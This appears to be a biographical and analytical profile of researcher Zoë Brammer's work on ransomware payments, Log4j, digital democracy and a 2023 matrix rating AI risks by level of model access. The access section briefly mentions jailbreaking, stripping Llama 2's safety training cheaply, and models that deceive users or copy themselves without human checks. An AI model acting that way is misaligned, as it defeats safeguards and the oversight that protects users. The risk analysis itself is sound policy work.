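# Zoë Brammer: career and work at the Institute for Security and Technology

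## Who is Zoë Brammer, and what has her career been?

Zoë Brammer is a technology policy researcher who works on strategic foresight at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Strategic foresight means working through several possible futures so that people can prepare for more than the most likely one. She previously worked on cybersecurity and AI at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Her reports there covered ransom payments, open-source software and, in 2023, the link between access to AI models and the risk they pose. IST announced her hiring about six months after she graduated, and her public profiles list no other employers.

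The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a nonpartisan nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its chief executive and co-founder, Philip Reiner, previously served in President Obama's White House and at the Pentagon, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Philip Reiner*. IST went by Technology for Global Security until it took its present name in August 2020, so Brammer joined it early.

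For most of its work, IST brings together experts from industry, government and civil society in working groups, adds surveys and interviews, and turns the results into reports and recommendations. It describes itself as a "critical action think tank", by which it means that its staff keep pressing for recommendations after publishing them and track whether anyone carries them out. In 2025, by its own count, IST held more than 70 working groups, roundtables and workshops and issued 97 recommendations. Those figures don't include how many of the recommendations governments or companies adopted.

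While Brammer was at IST, it divided this work into three areas. Future of Digital Security covered the risks of society's dependence on digital technology, and Geopolitics of Technology covered technology's effects on world politics and supply chains. Innovation and Catastrophic Risk used technical expertise to assess emerging dangers to global stability. AI had no area of its own until IST regrouped its work into a cybersecurity centre, a centre for technology and strategic stability, and an AI portfolio that includes loss of control and self-improving AI.

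### Education and student work

Brammer holds BAs in International Relations and Economics from Clark University in Massachusetts. She also completed the General Course at the London School of Economics, a year of study for undergraduates from universities abroad. Both facts come from the Institute for Security and Technology's alumni profile *Zoë Brammer*.

In 2020, while still at Clark, she took part in a security studies programme at Collegium Civitas, a university in Warsaw. Because of the pandemic, the students took the course online and then did an online research internship at the Terrorism Research Center, a think tank within the university. Each intern wrote a paper with guidance from the centre's experts. *Security and Society in the Information Age. Volume 3* (Piasecka and Maniszewska, 2021) contains fourteen of these papers, including Brammer's. Wilson, in *Security and Society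 in the Information Age*, describes the series as an annual collection of student research.

Her paper, *Active Cyber Defense and Operational Environment Preparation*, begins by arguing that states' military strategies had focused mostly on offence, in pursuit of "cyber dominance", meaning lasting superiority in the parts of cyberspace that matter most to them. Brammer thinks this is a poor aim, partly because no state can own most of the machines and software involved. States also need to know who attacked them before they can retaliate, and attackers who route their operations through other people's servers are hard to identify, a difficulty specialists call the attribution problem. She adds that the law on cyber warfare is unclear.

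The point about ownership is weaker than it looks, because the definition of dominance she quotes covers only a state's own critical elements of cyberspace, and a state might dominate those without owning the rest. Her figures on private ownership support the case better. She notes that private firms own about 85 percent of critical infrastructure in the US, and that the government is reluctant to oversee their network security while the firms are reluctant to accept liability for the nation's. Offence then becomes tempting because it needs less cooperation between government and firms.

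Her alternative has two parts. Active cyber defence means finding, analysing and countering threats as they happen, rather than keeping software up to date and waiting. Some definitions include operations inside other people's networks, but Brammer mostly keeps to defence within one's own. The main difficulty is speed. An effective response between two neighbouring computers may have to come within milliseconds, but a person who has to think and type takes seconds to minutes. Drawing on earlier research, Brammer lists six functions that such a defence must perform, from sensing an intrusion to managing the mission. She places the main gap in "messaging and control", the way defensive tools communicate. The tools lacked a shared channel, interface and set of messages, so one tool could not reliably alert another. Fixing that would allow much more automation. She does not recommend full automation,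 because a system with no person in it could mistake a minor threat for a major one and set off a conflict, or mistake a major threat for a minor one.

The other part borrows from how armies prepare for battle by studying the weather, the enemy and the terrain. In a network, the enemy is often hidden. Brammer treats patterns of user behaviour as the weather, because ordinary traffic makes hostile activity harder to spot. The terrain is the infrastructure: computers, storage, software and access rules. A defender who knows both can draw up a table that matches each course an attacker might take with the signs that would reveal it. With that table, the defender can infer what the attacker wants and can sometimes alter the network to push the attacker down a chosen path.

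She ends with three recommendations: common technical standards, more cybersecurity exercises, and an international community that shares data and good practice. Because resources are limited, she wants each to serve both parts of the defence at once. She writes that a community of states would allow active defence outside a single state's network, which brings back some of the ambiguity between defence and offence that she had mostly set aside. The paper synthesises other people's research and has no experiment or data of its own, but it is a fair sample of her early interests. In the biographical note that Maniszewska and Piasecka printed with it, she said she hoped to write something longer on preparing for cyber threats and pandemic disease.

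Brammer has no recorded job before IST. The Tech Policy Press profile *Zoë Brammer* mentions only independent projects from that period, on subjects ranging from water scarcity and cycles of conflict to how extremist propaganda changed with the rise of the internet. Her speaker profile for the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity meeting, lists the Warsaw series, Inkstick Media and the NatSpecs Blog among the outlets for her writing. The NatSpecs Blog is IST's own blog for posts by its staff (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025).

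### At the Institute for Security and Technology

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, announced on 1 November 2021 that Brammer and a colleague had joined as full-time staff to expand its work on cyber and information security (*IST Announces New Personnel, New Initiative*, 2021). That is the only firm date in her career at IST. The same notice dates her Clark degrees to May 2021.

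She went on to hold at least three titles, though the profiles that list them are undated. Tech Policy Press lists her as senior analyst for cyber and information operations, and her profile at Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, lists her as cyber and information operations associate. IST gives her last title as senior associate for cybersecurity and emerging technologies. The subjects she covered suggest that she held the titles in that order. As senior analyst, she worked on digital systems and democracy, ransomware, cryptocurrency and Web3, a proposed version of the web that runs on blockchains. As cyber and information operations associate, she also managed projects on open-source software security and open-source AI, and AI is prominent in IST's account of her final role.

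IST names four projects to which she contributed, and a few technical terms are needed to follow them.

The Ransomware Task Force brings together people from different sectors to combat ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data, usually by encrypting it, so that the attacker can demand payment. Dark Reading describes Brammer as the task force's lead researcher. The Open Source Software Security Initiative dealt with software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. Much commercial software contains such code, so a flaw in one widely used component can affect many products. The Digital Cognition and Democracy Initiative looked at how digital systems affect how people think, and what that means for democratic politics.

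The fourth project, the AI Foundation Model Access Initiative, led to the 2023 report. A foundation model is a large AI model that performs well across many tasks and can be used to build other products. Its weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without asking the developer. Many developers therefore keep the weights private and offer an API, an interface that lets outsiders use the model while it stays on the developer's servers.

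Across these projects, IST credits her as a lead researcher, process facilitator, project manager and frequent public speaker. IST works through expert groups, which need someone to run the meetings and get the participants to agree on a text, and Brammer seems to have often done this as well as the research. This makes her own contribution harder to measure, since a working group's report carries its members' views as well as those of the person who drafted it.

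### At Google DeepMind

IST now lists Brammer as an alum but gives no leaving date, and profiles of her in her current job give no start date. Her move can be dated only to sometime between the 2023 AI report and the 2026 SXSW London technology and culture festival.

SXSW London's profile *Zoë Brammer* describes her as a Strategic Foresight Manager who turns research on AI and society into new kinds of exercise that help decision-makers prepare for the long-term effects of the most advanced AI systems. The Foresight Institute's *Zoë Brammer* adds that she focuses on the future of AI for science. She works in the same field as Ankur Vora, Google DeepMind's Head of Strategic Foresight, whose aim is "building collective preparedness for advanced AI systems", according to the Foresight Institute's *Ankur Vora*.

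Brammer, Vora and colleagues make the case in *Science 2030* for role-playing games as a tool of AI governance. The article came out after April 2025, since it refers to AI 2027, a scenario from that month. They argue that policy papers and roundtables are often too slow or too vague for a technology that moves this fast and has so many uses. They find forecasts and written scenarios useful, but these don't require readers to make decisions, as a game does, while other players with different incentives are making theirs. Armed forces have long used such games, which the article traces to the tabletop exercises that a Prussian baron and his son devised for army officers in the early nineteenth century.

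Their direct model is Intelligence Rising, a game from the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay. It simulates paths that AI capabilities and risks might take, and players act out the resulting tensions and trade-offs. More than 250 people from governments, technology firms, think tanks and elsewhere had played it by the time of the article. One of Brammer's co-authors, Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge, has also studied such games in Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues' *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025).

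Google DeepMind wanted a similar game about AI's effects on science and society. Brammer and colleagues give two reasons for choosing science. They believe it could be AI's most consequential application. It also suits the format, because scientific progress depends on policymakers, funders, academic researchers and company laboratories working together despite different incentives, timescales and ethical outlooks. A game can let players find out where those differences clash.

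It is harder to say how much anyone learns this way. We can infer from the number of people who have played Intelligence Rising that there is demand for such games, but little about whether the players later made better decisions. Designers also limit a game by choosing which developments can happen in it. Brammer had acknowledged a similar limit in her student paper. She recommended cybersecurity exercises as a way to study how people decide and adapt under pressure, but granted that isolated and controlled conditions do not represent reality. *Science 2030* is perhaps most useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to look for, and least useful if players treat what happened in the game as a forecast.

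The game has since been shown publicly at SXSW London 2026, in an interactive session called *Decision-Making at the Edge* with experts from Google DeepMind, Technology Strategy Roleplay and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of high-risk research. The plan was to present *Science 2030* as a way to test the next five years of AI for science, then lead the audience through a live exercise in spotting early signs of change. The festival's description doesn't name the speakers, but Brammer has a profile on the festival's site, so she was probably one of them.

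## What did Brammer contribute to IST's work on cybersecurity and democracy?

Brammer worked on ransomware longer than on any other subject at IST. She did this work for the Ransomware Task Force, which published its founding report, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Combating Ransomware* (2021), the spring before she was hired. The task force wanted to deter ransomware attacks by making them less profitable, which required a clear account of how money moves from victim to criminal. IST's staff looked for one that covered every step from attack to cash-out but could not find it.

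### The map of ransom payments

Brammer set out to supply that picture in *Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (2022), a short paper built around one large diagram. She is its only named author, though she describes the research as the work of IST staff. They began by merging existing maps from FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial crimes unit), testimony to Congress and the task force's first report, and resolving the conflicts between them. They then interviewed experts from law enforcement, insurance, finance and cryptocurrency tracing, and asked three of the task force's working groups for comments. Finally, they worked out what information each stage of a payment produces and who might be able to see it.

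In outline, the process has six steps: attack, negotiation, payment, obfuscation (hiding where the money came from), cash-out and resourcing (spending the proceeds on malware, staff and tools for further attacks). The full diagram divides the payment into three phases. It is meant to show where to add "friction", IST's word for any measure that makes it harder for criminals to receive and use ransom money. Brammer leaves the choice of measures to later work, but some are fairly easy to infer by following a single ransom.

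When a gang locks a company's files, the company can ask the police or No More Ransom, which offers free decryption tools, for a way to unlock them, but usually no key is available. If the company decides to pay, it probably has to buy cryptocurrency, and many victims hire an incident response firm to help. The company's bank sends the money to a firm that specialises in ransom payments, or directly to a cryptocurrency business, which converts it. In this first phase, the response firm may see the ransom note, the amount demanded and the attackers' messages. An insurer often knows the amount and the type of ransomware, and influences how the company responds, but most victims have no cyber insurance. The bank may not know the transfer is a ransom unless the company says so. The obvious way to add friction here is to require victims and their response firms to tell the government before they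 pay, which the task force proposed in 2021.

In the second phase, the cryptocurrency goes to the gang's wallet, and the gang usually splits it among several others. Most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger, so blockchain analysis firms can follow the money once someone tells them which address received it. From that address they may find others the gang controls and services it pays for. If they pass this on quickly, the police have some chance of seizing the funds.

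In the third phase, the gang tries to hide where its money came from. It may use a mixer, a service that blends many users' coins so that outsiders can't easily tell whose are whose, or move the money through a series of exchanges and dark-net markets. It can then convert the money to ordinary currency, leave it in cryptocurrency, or buy things that hold their value, such as gold. Exchanges that follow anti-money-laundering rules know who their customers are and are well placed to stop a withdrawal, so the gang has reason to choose an exchange that ignores the rules.

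The map doesn't show how much money takes each route, so it is hard to know where friction would matter most. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2023) provides some of the missing data, drawn from 13,497 ransom payments worth more than $101 million. It separates commodity ransomware from the more professional ransomware-as-a-service, in which developers lease their malware to other criminals, and finds striking differences in how quickly criminals launder the money and how much of it goes through exchanges. A measure aimed at one market might therefore have little effect on the other. Brammer also left open whether the firms on her map could actually obtain the information they were positioned to see, and whether the law would let them share it.

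### Testing the map against real attackers

Six months later, Brammer plotted the behaviour of real attackers on the map in *Mapping Threat Actor Behavior in the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (2023), which she calls a mini-pilot. It covers four cases. A blockchain analysis firm supplied raw data for three, each about a particular group or actor. For the fourth, she combined published accounts of common ransomware methods with an incident response firm's study of one group. IST's staff removed any remaining names, marked in red each type of business that the attackers had used, and combined the four maps into a fifth.

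One group used a malware-as-a-service provider and a "crypting" service, which disguises malware from antivirus software. It also used a mixer, an exchange and a "bulletproof" host, which tolerates criminal customers. Another relied largely on businesses with many honest customers, including a cloud provider and an antivirus vendor. All three groups in the blockchain data used a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where a user is connecting from. The original map had left VPN providers out, so IST added them. It also corrected the map's treatment of merchant services, which are usually regulated.

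Most of the businesses the pilot identified provided services that attackers needed to prepare and carry out attacks, and had no direct part in paying or laundering ransoms. Attackers sometimes paid for these services from wallets linked to earlier attacks, so tracing an old ransom might give warning of a new one. Resourcing was already the sixth step in the 2022 outline, although IST presented it as a newly discovered phase. The pilot added detail about what attackers buy.

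Four cases are enough to find gaps in a map but too few to establish how common any of this behaviour is. Brammer also hoped to learn which kinds of disruption would work best and where to apply them, but the pilot didn't test any, and she left the search for the most promising targets to later work.

Her classification of the businesses is inconsistent too. She lists malware-as-a-service providers and sellers of webshells (programs for controlling a hacked web server) as legitimate, but a page later says they exist for malicious activity. In a 2022 paper she wrote that mixers were not inherently illicit, but in a 2023 paper she put them among services that exist for crime. The classification matters for policy because governments would want to shut down criminal services but get help from legitimate ones.

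Brammer discussed the map at the 2023 RSA Conference on a panel about opportunities for friction. According to RSAC's *Ransomware & Constant Threats*, she explained that people can open a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name but leave a trail on the blockchain. Her fellow panellist Jacqueline Koven, of the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, argued against punishing victims who pay, because they would then report fewer attacks. Chainalysis has an interest in the matter because it depends on payment data, but the argument seems sound, since a company that broke the law by paying would have a good reason to keep quiet.

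### Who shares what they see

Brammer returned to the question of sharing in *Information Sharing in the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (2024). A task force working group had talked through an imagined attack, from its discovery to the investigation after the victim paid, and concluded that sharing was almost entirely voluntary. Most victims don't tell their bank that a payment is a ransom, partly because they fear liability and bad publicity, so the bank may have no grounds to file the suspicious activity report that the Treasury wants. The Atlantic Council (2022) had found a similar problem. Federal law enforcement complained that company lawyers kept citing legal limits on sharing.

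She then matched the US government's main reporting channels, which collect different information, to the payment map. The FBI asks for bank details and transaction amounts on its online form, and Brammer wanted it to ask for more about cryptocurrency, such as wallet addresses. The Treasury did not explicitly require details of cryptocurrency transactions in its suspicious activity reports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took a written description of the incident, while a separate Homeland Security system took technical evidence, often from researchers whose reports were not linked to a victim's. Several agencies could therefore hold parts of the same case without any of them having enough information to act.

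Brammer prefers a single reporting process, with standard forms as the fallback. She also wants the government to send useful information back to the private sector. She notes that a 2015 law gives those who share information some protection from liability, but she leaves open whether it is enough. A 2022 law was due to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency had finished its rules, but reporting would have remained voluntary for many other victims.

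Her evidence that sharing works comes from three successes:

- **Hive:** The FBI spent seven months inside this ransomware gang's network and passed decryption keys to victims, saving them an estimated $130 million.
- **Emotet:** Police in several countries took over a network of infected computers that ransomware gangs had used to reach their victims.
- **Colonial Pipeline:** The US fuel company paid about 75 bitcoins, and investigators recovered 63.7 of them with help from blockchain analysis.

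In each case, victims and private firms gave the government timely information, and police got into the attackers' systems or, in the Colonial case, their wallet. Brammer acknowledges that both the sharing and the access depend partly on chance, but later writes that sharing predicted success. Three successes can't support that, since failed operations may have involved just as much sharing. Hive also fits the claim poorly, because only about a fifth of its victims had reported problems to law enforcement, and the FBI found others through the gang's own servers. More reports would probably have helped, but access to the gang's systems seems to have mattered more.

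Ransom payments have fallen since this work began. They peaked in 2023, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which cites Treasury data and partly credits law enforcement for the decline. Total payments also fell in 2025, although the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 as gangs targeted larger victims, according to Chainalysis figures in The Record. Crediting Brammer's map with any of the decline would be hard to justify. The Ransomware Task Force made 48 recommendations in 2021, and *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later* concluded in 2026 that progress had slowed.

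### Log4j and open-source software

Brammer wrote *Castles Built on Sand* (2023) with Silas Cutler, Marc Rogers and Megan Stifel. It uses a flaw in Log4j, which is free software, to argue that companies should do more to look after the open-source code they depend on. Java programs use Log4j to record events such as errors and user activity. In 2013 it gained a feature, which few projects needed, that could look up information on other machines while writing an entry.

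An attacker could exploit the feature without a password by sending a server a line of text containing the address of a machine the attacker controlled. When Log4j recorded the text, it treated part of it as an instruction, contacted that machine, and could download and run the code that came back. In a simpler version of the attack, the server's request to that machine carried secrets such as login credentials.

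A researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw in Log4j on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. Within a day, criminals were using it to mine cryptocurrency and add machines to botnets, and within a week ransomware groups had adopted it. Repair was much slower, because Log4j was built into so many other products that many companies didn't know they had it. Four months after disclosure, 36 percent of the copies developers downloaded from a major Java repository were still vulnerable.

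Brammer and her co-authors compare this with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software that attackers were slower to exploit. They conclude that defenders have less and less time to react. The evidence for a trend is thin, because attackers were also slower to exploit their third example, a flaw from 2019. Their criticism of severity scores is stronger. A flaw in a later version of Log4j was first scored three and then, after an outcry, nine, which meant fixing it within hours. Attackers could exploit the flaw only under unusual conditions, so some organisations may have rushed to fix something that didn't affect them.

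Their main recommendation is a "shared responsibility model", in which companies would review open-source code as carefully as their own, report the bugs they find, and help maintain the projects they rely on. The authors also want more support for existing secure development frameworks. The US government could use its buying power to require these practices, and suppliers could publish a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The authors recommend judging each vulnerability by its risk to a particular organisation. They also propose government teams to advise smaller businesses and a public database of products that contain vulnerable components.

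More corporate involvement could make work harder for the volunteers. The authors acknowledge that it might change the nature of open-source projects or bring many useless contributions, as happened after Hacktoberfest, an event that encourages people to contribute code. They reply that the extra resources are far more likely to help than to harm, but offer no evidence for this. Volunteers would have to check the bug reports companies send, so reports without fixes or money would add to their work. The authors do ask companies to provide both fixes and money. They also accept that small suppliers might need help to meet the government's requirements, but don't say who would pay for it.

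### Digital technology and democracy

Brammer had a smaller part in the Digital Cognition and Democracy Initiative. Her colleague Leah Walker wrote its capstone report, which lists Brammer among the project's staff. The two of them wrote three of the six companion papers: *Shortcutting Critical Thinking*, *Exploiting Emotions* and *Modulating Trust* (all 2022).

Brammer put the initiative's argument to a wider audience the day before the 2022 US midterm elections. Brammer and Reiner (2022), in *Democracy Gone Digital*, claim that digital tools are weakening people's cognitive faculties and, through them, democracy. Their leading example is the hammer attack on Nancy Pelosi's husband, by a man who they say was partly radicalised online. They propose four areas for intervention:

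- giving people more control over the information they see;
- tempering the false confidence that comes from having information within easy reach;
- understanding how overconfidence and bias make people susceptible to disinformation;
- countering the convenience that lets people skip critical thinking and debate.

These are closer to problems than to policies, and the article has little on how to solve them.

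The causal claim goes further than the research behind it. *Rewired* (Walker, 2022) describes the project's method as a "hypothesis-building exercise" that drew on expert discussions and a selection of existing studies. In the critical thinking paper, Walker and Brammer write that digital technologies are "not the sole cause" of the problems and that the links need more fundamental research. Yet the article presents a hypothesis about cognitive decline as something "our research found". A single violent attack can't establish causation either, because it doesn't show what the attacker would have done without the internet.

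Later research hasn't settled the matter. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) reviewed more than 500 studies in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, but they set out to collect risks and negative associations, so their review can't show the overall balance of harms and benefits. ExpertFile's *Digital Dementia* describes a review of more than 136 studies in which technology use was associated with better cognitive ageing. This is also only a correlation, and people with better cognition may find technology easier to use.

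Even firm evidence of harm to cognition would not prove harm to democracy. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev (2021), in *Technology and democracy*, note evidence both for blaming the internet for democracy's retreat and for celebrating it as a tool of liberation. Pomerantsev sat on the initiative's advisory committee.

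## How did Brammer's 2023 report link access to AI models with risk?

By 2023, AI developers were arguing over whether to let anyone copy and change their models, as people can with the code discussed in Brammer's Log4j paper. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) examines how access to foundation models and their components affects the risk they pose to individuals, groups and society. It uses a matrix to rate six kinds of risk at seven levels of access.

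Events in 2023 explain why Brammer studied access to AI models. In February, Meta released its language model LLaMA to approved researchers only. The weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests, and developers soon built a series of variants. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. In October, President Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The NTIA, the agency responsible, didn't ask for public comments until February 2024, so Brammer was writing before the US government had reached its own view.

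Brammer thought the public debate had borrowed the choice between "open" and "closed" from older arguments about software, where it fits better. An AI model has several parts, and its developer can release any combination of them to any group of people. She lists the four that developers most often release: the architecture (code that sets the model's structure), the weights, the code for training and running the model, and the algorithms that adjust the weights during training. People were also using the words loosely. For example, Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence set special terms for the largest companies and barred everyone from using it to train other models.

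### How IST produced the report

The work took six months. IST held closed meetings with AI developers, researchers and practitioners, interviewed experts, and sent a survey to people at leading AI laboratories, think tanks, governments and universities. IST staff added their own research, and the working group revised the matrix over many rounds of debate. The group's early meetings convinced Brammer that classing models as either open or closed didn't match the technical reality, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023).

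Brammer is the report's sole author. She names 15 contributors and thanks others who could not be named publicly, but notes that members of the group don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Three of the 15 (Elizabeth Seger, Markus Anderljung and Aviv Ovadya) had also worked on *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to open-source, at least at first.

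Brammer took her definition of a foundation model from the paper by Seger and colleagues. That paper covered only "highly capable" models, which often match or outperform people, so it is safest to read Brammer's ratings as applying to the most advanced systems.

Some of the ratings had little research behind them, and Brammer says where she relied on the group's judgement instead. She knew of no study that had found AI systems acting without human oversight, which is one of the six risks. The matrix is a set of expert judgements on a five-step scale from low to high. It doesn't give probabilities or estimate how much harm would follow.

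### Seven levels of access

Much of the scale comes from Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out six options: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (through a website, for instance), API access, downloadable and fully open. Brammer dropped staged release as a separate level and combined hosted access with basic API access. She also added a more revealing kind of API and split downloadable models by whether users must apply for them.

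She also added the publication of a technical paper. Percy Liang's team at Stanford, which she credits as another influence, had already treated this as a form of release. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) divided the release decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. Brammer's scale is mostly about what to release and a little about who receives it. She acknowledges that it leaves out timing and most limits on distribution.

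Her third influence was Toby Shevlane, who argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that a developer can let people use a model as a tool without giving them the information needed to copy or modify it. Levels 2 and 3 of Brammer's scale work like this.

Models at Level 0 are fully closed. No one outside the company can access them, and sometimes only part of the company can. The developer keeps full control. Brammer gives DeepMind's language model Gopher as one example.

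At Level 1, paper publication, outsiders learn how the developer built the model, sometimes down to the training settings and code. The developer gives up control over what readers do with that knowledge. Those who gain most are in what Brammer calls a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the findings but not to make them independently. How much the loss of control matters depends on what the paper contains and whether readers could have learned the same things legitimately elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), dated the same day as IST's announcement of the report, called for a similar comparison for open models in general.

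At Level 2, query API access, users can send requests to the model and receive its output, but they can't see how the model produced it. The developer no longer decides every use of the model, though it can still filter requests, limit their number and withdraw access if a problem appears.

Level 3, modular API access, also lets users look at some of the model's components or learn about its training, so researchers can examine its output more critically. The developer can still log what users do, stop them from modifying the model and revoke their access. However, the developer gives up some secrecy, and users may learn enough to make reverse engineering easier. Brammer uses "structured access" here to mean gradually opening a model's components, while Shevlane uses it for any controlled interaction. Her example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in increasingly large versions over nine months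 in 2019. Solaiman classifies the same case as staged release.

The biggest change comes at Level 4, gated downloadable access, where approved or registered users run the model on their own machines. They can fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes) and remove its safety features. The developer may know who they are and can hold them to terms of use, but it can't reliably see what they do, and one of them may leak the model. Large models were too demanding for ordinary computers in 2023, but Brammer expected this barrier to weaken as laboratories released smaller but still powerful models.

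At Level 5, non-gated downloadable access, anyone can download the model without applying, and the developer no longer knows much about who has it. At Level 6, fully open, users get every component and can study or rebuild the whole system, and the developer can't take the release back. Brammer's examples include BLOOM, a multilingual model built by a coalition of volunteer researchers.

### Six risks and their sources

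Brammer rates each level against six risks:

- Race to the bottom: developers neglect safety, security and ethics in order to release products before their competitors.
- Malicious use: people use AI to do harm, for example through fraud, disinformation, surveillance of dissidents or attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Capability overhang: a model turns out to have abilities that its developers did not foresee.
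- Compliance failure: developers or users ignore the technical safeguards and legal rules for managing risk, or nobody can enforce them.
- Taking the human out of the loop: a model acts on its own decisions without human checks, deceives users without being told to, or improves or copies itself.
- Reinforcing bias: flawed design or biased training data lead a model to entrench prejudice and economic inequality.

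She also sorts the risks by source. Upstream risk comes from the model or its developer, and downstream risk comes from what users do with the model. She classes the race to the bottom, capability overhang and reinforcing bias as upstream, malicious use as downstream, and compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop as both.

This sorting helps identify whose behaviour a policy needs to change. It also affected the ratings, because leading laboratories usually have more money, computing power and expertise than users, even organised criminals. Brammer reasons that upstream risk generally builds up because a developer fails to act, and downstream risk because a user acts. However, a risk need not be tackled at its source. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024), IST's follow-up report, points out that developers can make malicious use less likely by acting before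 release.

### The matrix

These are the ratings Brammer gives in her text:

| Risk | Level 0: fully closed | Level 1: paper | Level 2: query API | Level 3: modular API | Level 4: gated download | Level 5: non-gated download | Level 6: fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
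| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Taking the human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The risk of malicious use never falls as access increases. It is low at Levels 0 and 1 because a criminal with at most a paper to work from would need great skill and resources to build or reverse-engineer the model. It rises to low-medium with a query API, because users can try "jailbreaking" (wording requests to get past the safeguards) and may obtain bomb-making instructions or material for fraud. It reaches medium with a modular API, since users understand the model better and need less skill and money to reproduce or adapt it for harm.

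Downloading raises the risk rating to medium-high, because the attacker has the model's architecture and any components that came with it. Brammer gives gated and non-gated downloads the same rating. Gating makes users easier to trace, but she doubts that it prevents much misuse, and the LLaMA leak supports her view.

Brammer rates the risk from fully open models as high because malicious users can alter them as far as their resources allow. Her evidence is an experiment by Pranav Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. This is good evidence that safety training offers little protection once the weights are public. But the researchers needed only the weights, so the result also applies to many downloadable models that are not fully open.

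Compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop have identical ratings, for similar reasons. Both risks stay low while the developer runs the model and can enforce its own rules. They start to rise when users have their own copies of the model, though gating slows the rise slightly.

The ratings in two other rows fall before they rise. Brammer rates the race to the bottom higher for a published paper than for a query API, because a paper can show competitors what a model does and where they might cut corners. Once a strong model is available for download, it becomes the standard that every competitor has to beat. Level 4 gets a lower rating than Level 5 because a gate may keep some competitors out. She bases the whole row on a "winner takes all" market, in which one model's success comes at the expense of the others.

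The risk of capability overhang also falls when access moves from a paper to an API. A developer can't control how people use a paper, but it can watch how they use an API and shut off access if the model does something unexpected. If the model can be downloaded, many people can modify it, so new abilities are more likely to emerge and the developer may never hear about them. The working group believed that outsiders discover most new abilities, though Brammer describes the implications of this risk as speculative.

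In the row for reinforcing bias, the risk rises and falls as access increases because openness helps outsiders find bias but can also spread a biased model to more people and make it harder to replace.

A fully closed model is rated medium-high for bias risk because its developer may build it into products while nobody outside can check it. If the developer publishes a paper that honestly describes possible causes of bias, the rating falls to low. That is a large drop for a model that may still be running in the same products, and Brammer seems to be rating the paper more than the model. The query API gets the highest rating in the row because it can bring a biased model to millions of people who can't see inside it. A modular API is rated medium-high because it has fewer users, and their expertise makes them less likely to accept biased output and more likely to report it.

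The report rates the risk of bias as medium for downloadable models. Fewer people have the computers to run them, and those who do can study them more closely, but they may not install a corrected version. Full openness gives researchers the best chance of finding bias, but the developer can't identify the people still using the old version or encourage them to update. Brammer thinks this largely cancels the benefit, so she rates fully open models as medium too.

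### What Brammer concluded

Brammer's main conclusion is that uninhibited access to AI models significantly increases risk in several categories. The risks of malicious use, compliance failure, capability overhang and taking the human out of the loop all increase with access. The risk of a race to the bottom also increases if the market rewards a single winner, while the risk of reinforcing bias fluctuates. She calls these conclusions preliminary.

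The matrix covers only risks because the project's purpose was to reduce harm, but Brammer acknowledges two main benefits of openness. Outside researchers can check and reproduce each other's work and look for flaws, which may eventually make systems more secure. Openness also makes it easier for new companies to compete, so a few companies are less likely to control the most powerful models. She says wider access has already brought these benefits in many cases.

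She still favours caution, because she thinks harm comes more easily than benefit. Users, laboratories and regulators must spend time and money before most benefits appear. Many of the risks already exist in the models or the laboratories, and a single person or small group can cause others, sometimes without significant new resources. Some of these risks can't be reversed once a model is released. This argument works well for malicious use but less well for bias, where her matrix gives fully open models a lower risk rating than those behind a query API.

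Openness also makes regulation harder. Rules for developers are much less effective when users can get unregulated models elsewhere, and Brammer notes that US rules would have to deal with models such as Falcon 40B, from the United Arab Emirates, to work. She adds that many forms of AI misuse are harder and more expensive to defend against than software flaws. Limiting the damage from deepfakes, for example, requires changes in society as well as in the models. She therefore prefers to address risks as far upstream as possible.

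She proposed a compromise that would keep many of the benefits without giving everyone unmediated access. Developers could use structured access, gating and rate limits, which hinder automated data scraping by capping how many requests a user can make in a given period. Governments could make developers and users liable for harm. She left the question of which measures would work best to the project's next phase.

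These measures would probably protect outside research better than they protect competition. Shevlane suggests, for instance, that academics could test the inner workings of a private model without receiving a copy. A competitor would still need the developer's permission to build on the model, and Solaiman warns that gating adds to the concentration of power by leaving critical decisions with the developer. To address this, Shevlane suggests that governments could regulate decisions about access, or developers could hand them to someone else.

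## How well does the 2023 report's analysis hold up, and what followed it?

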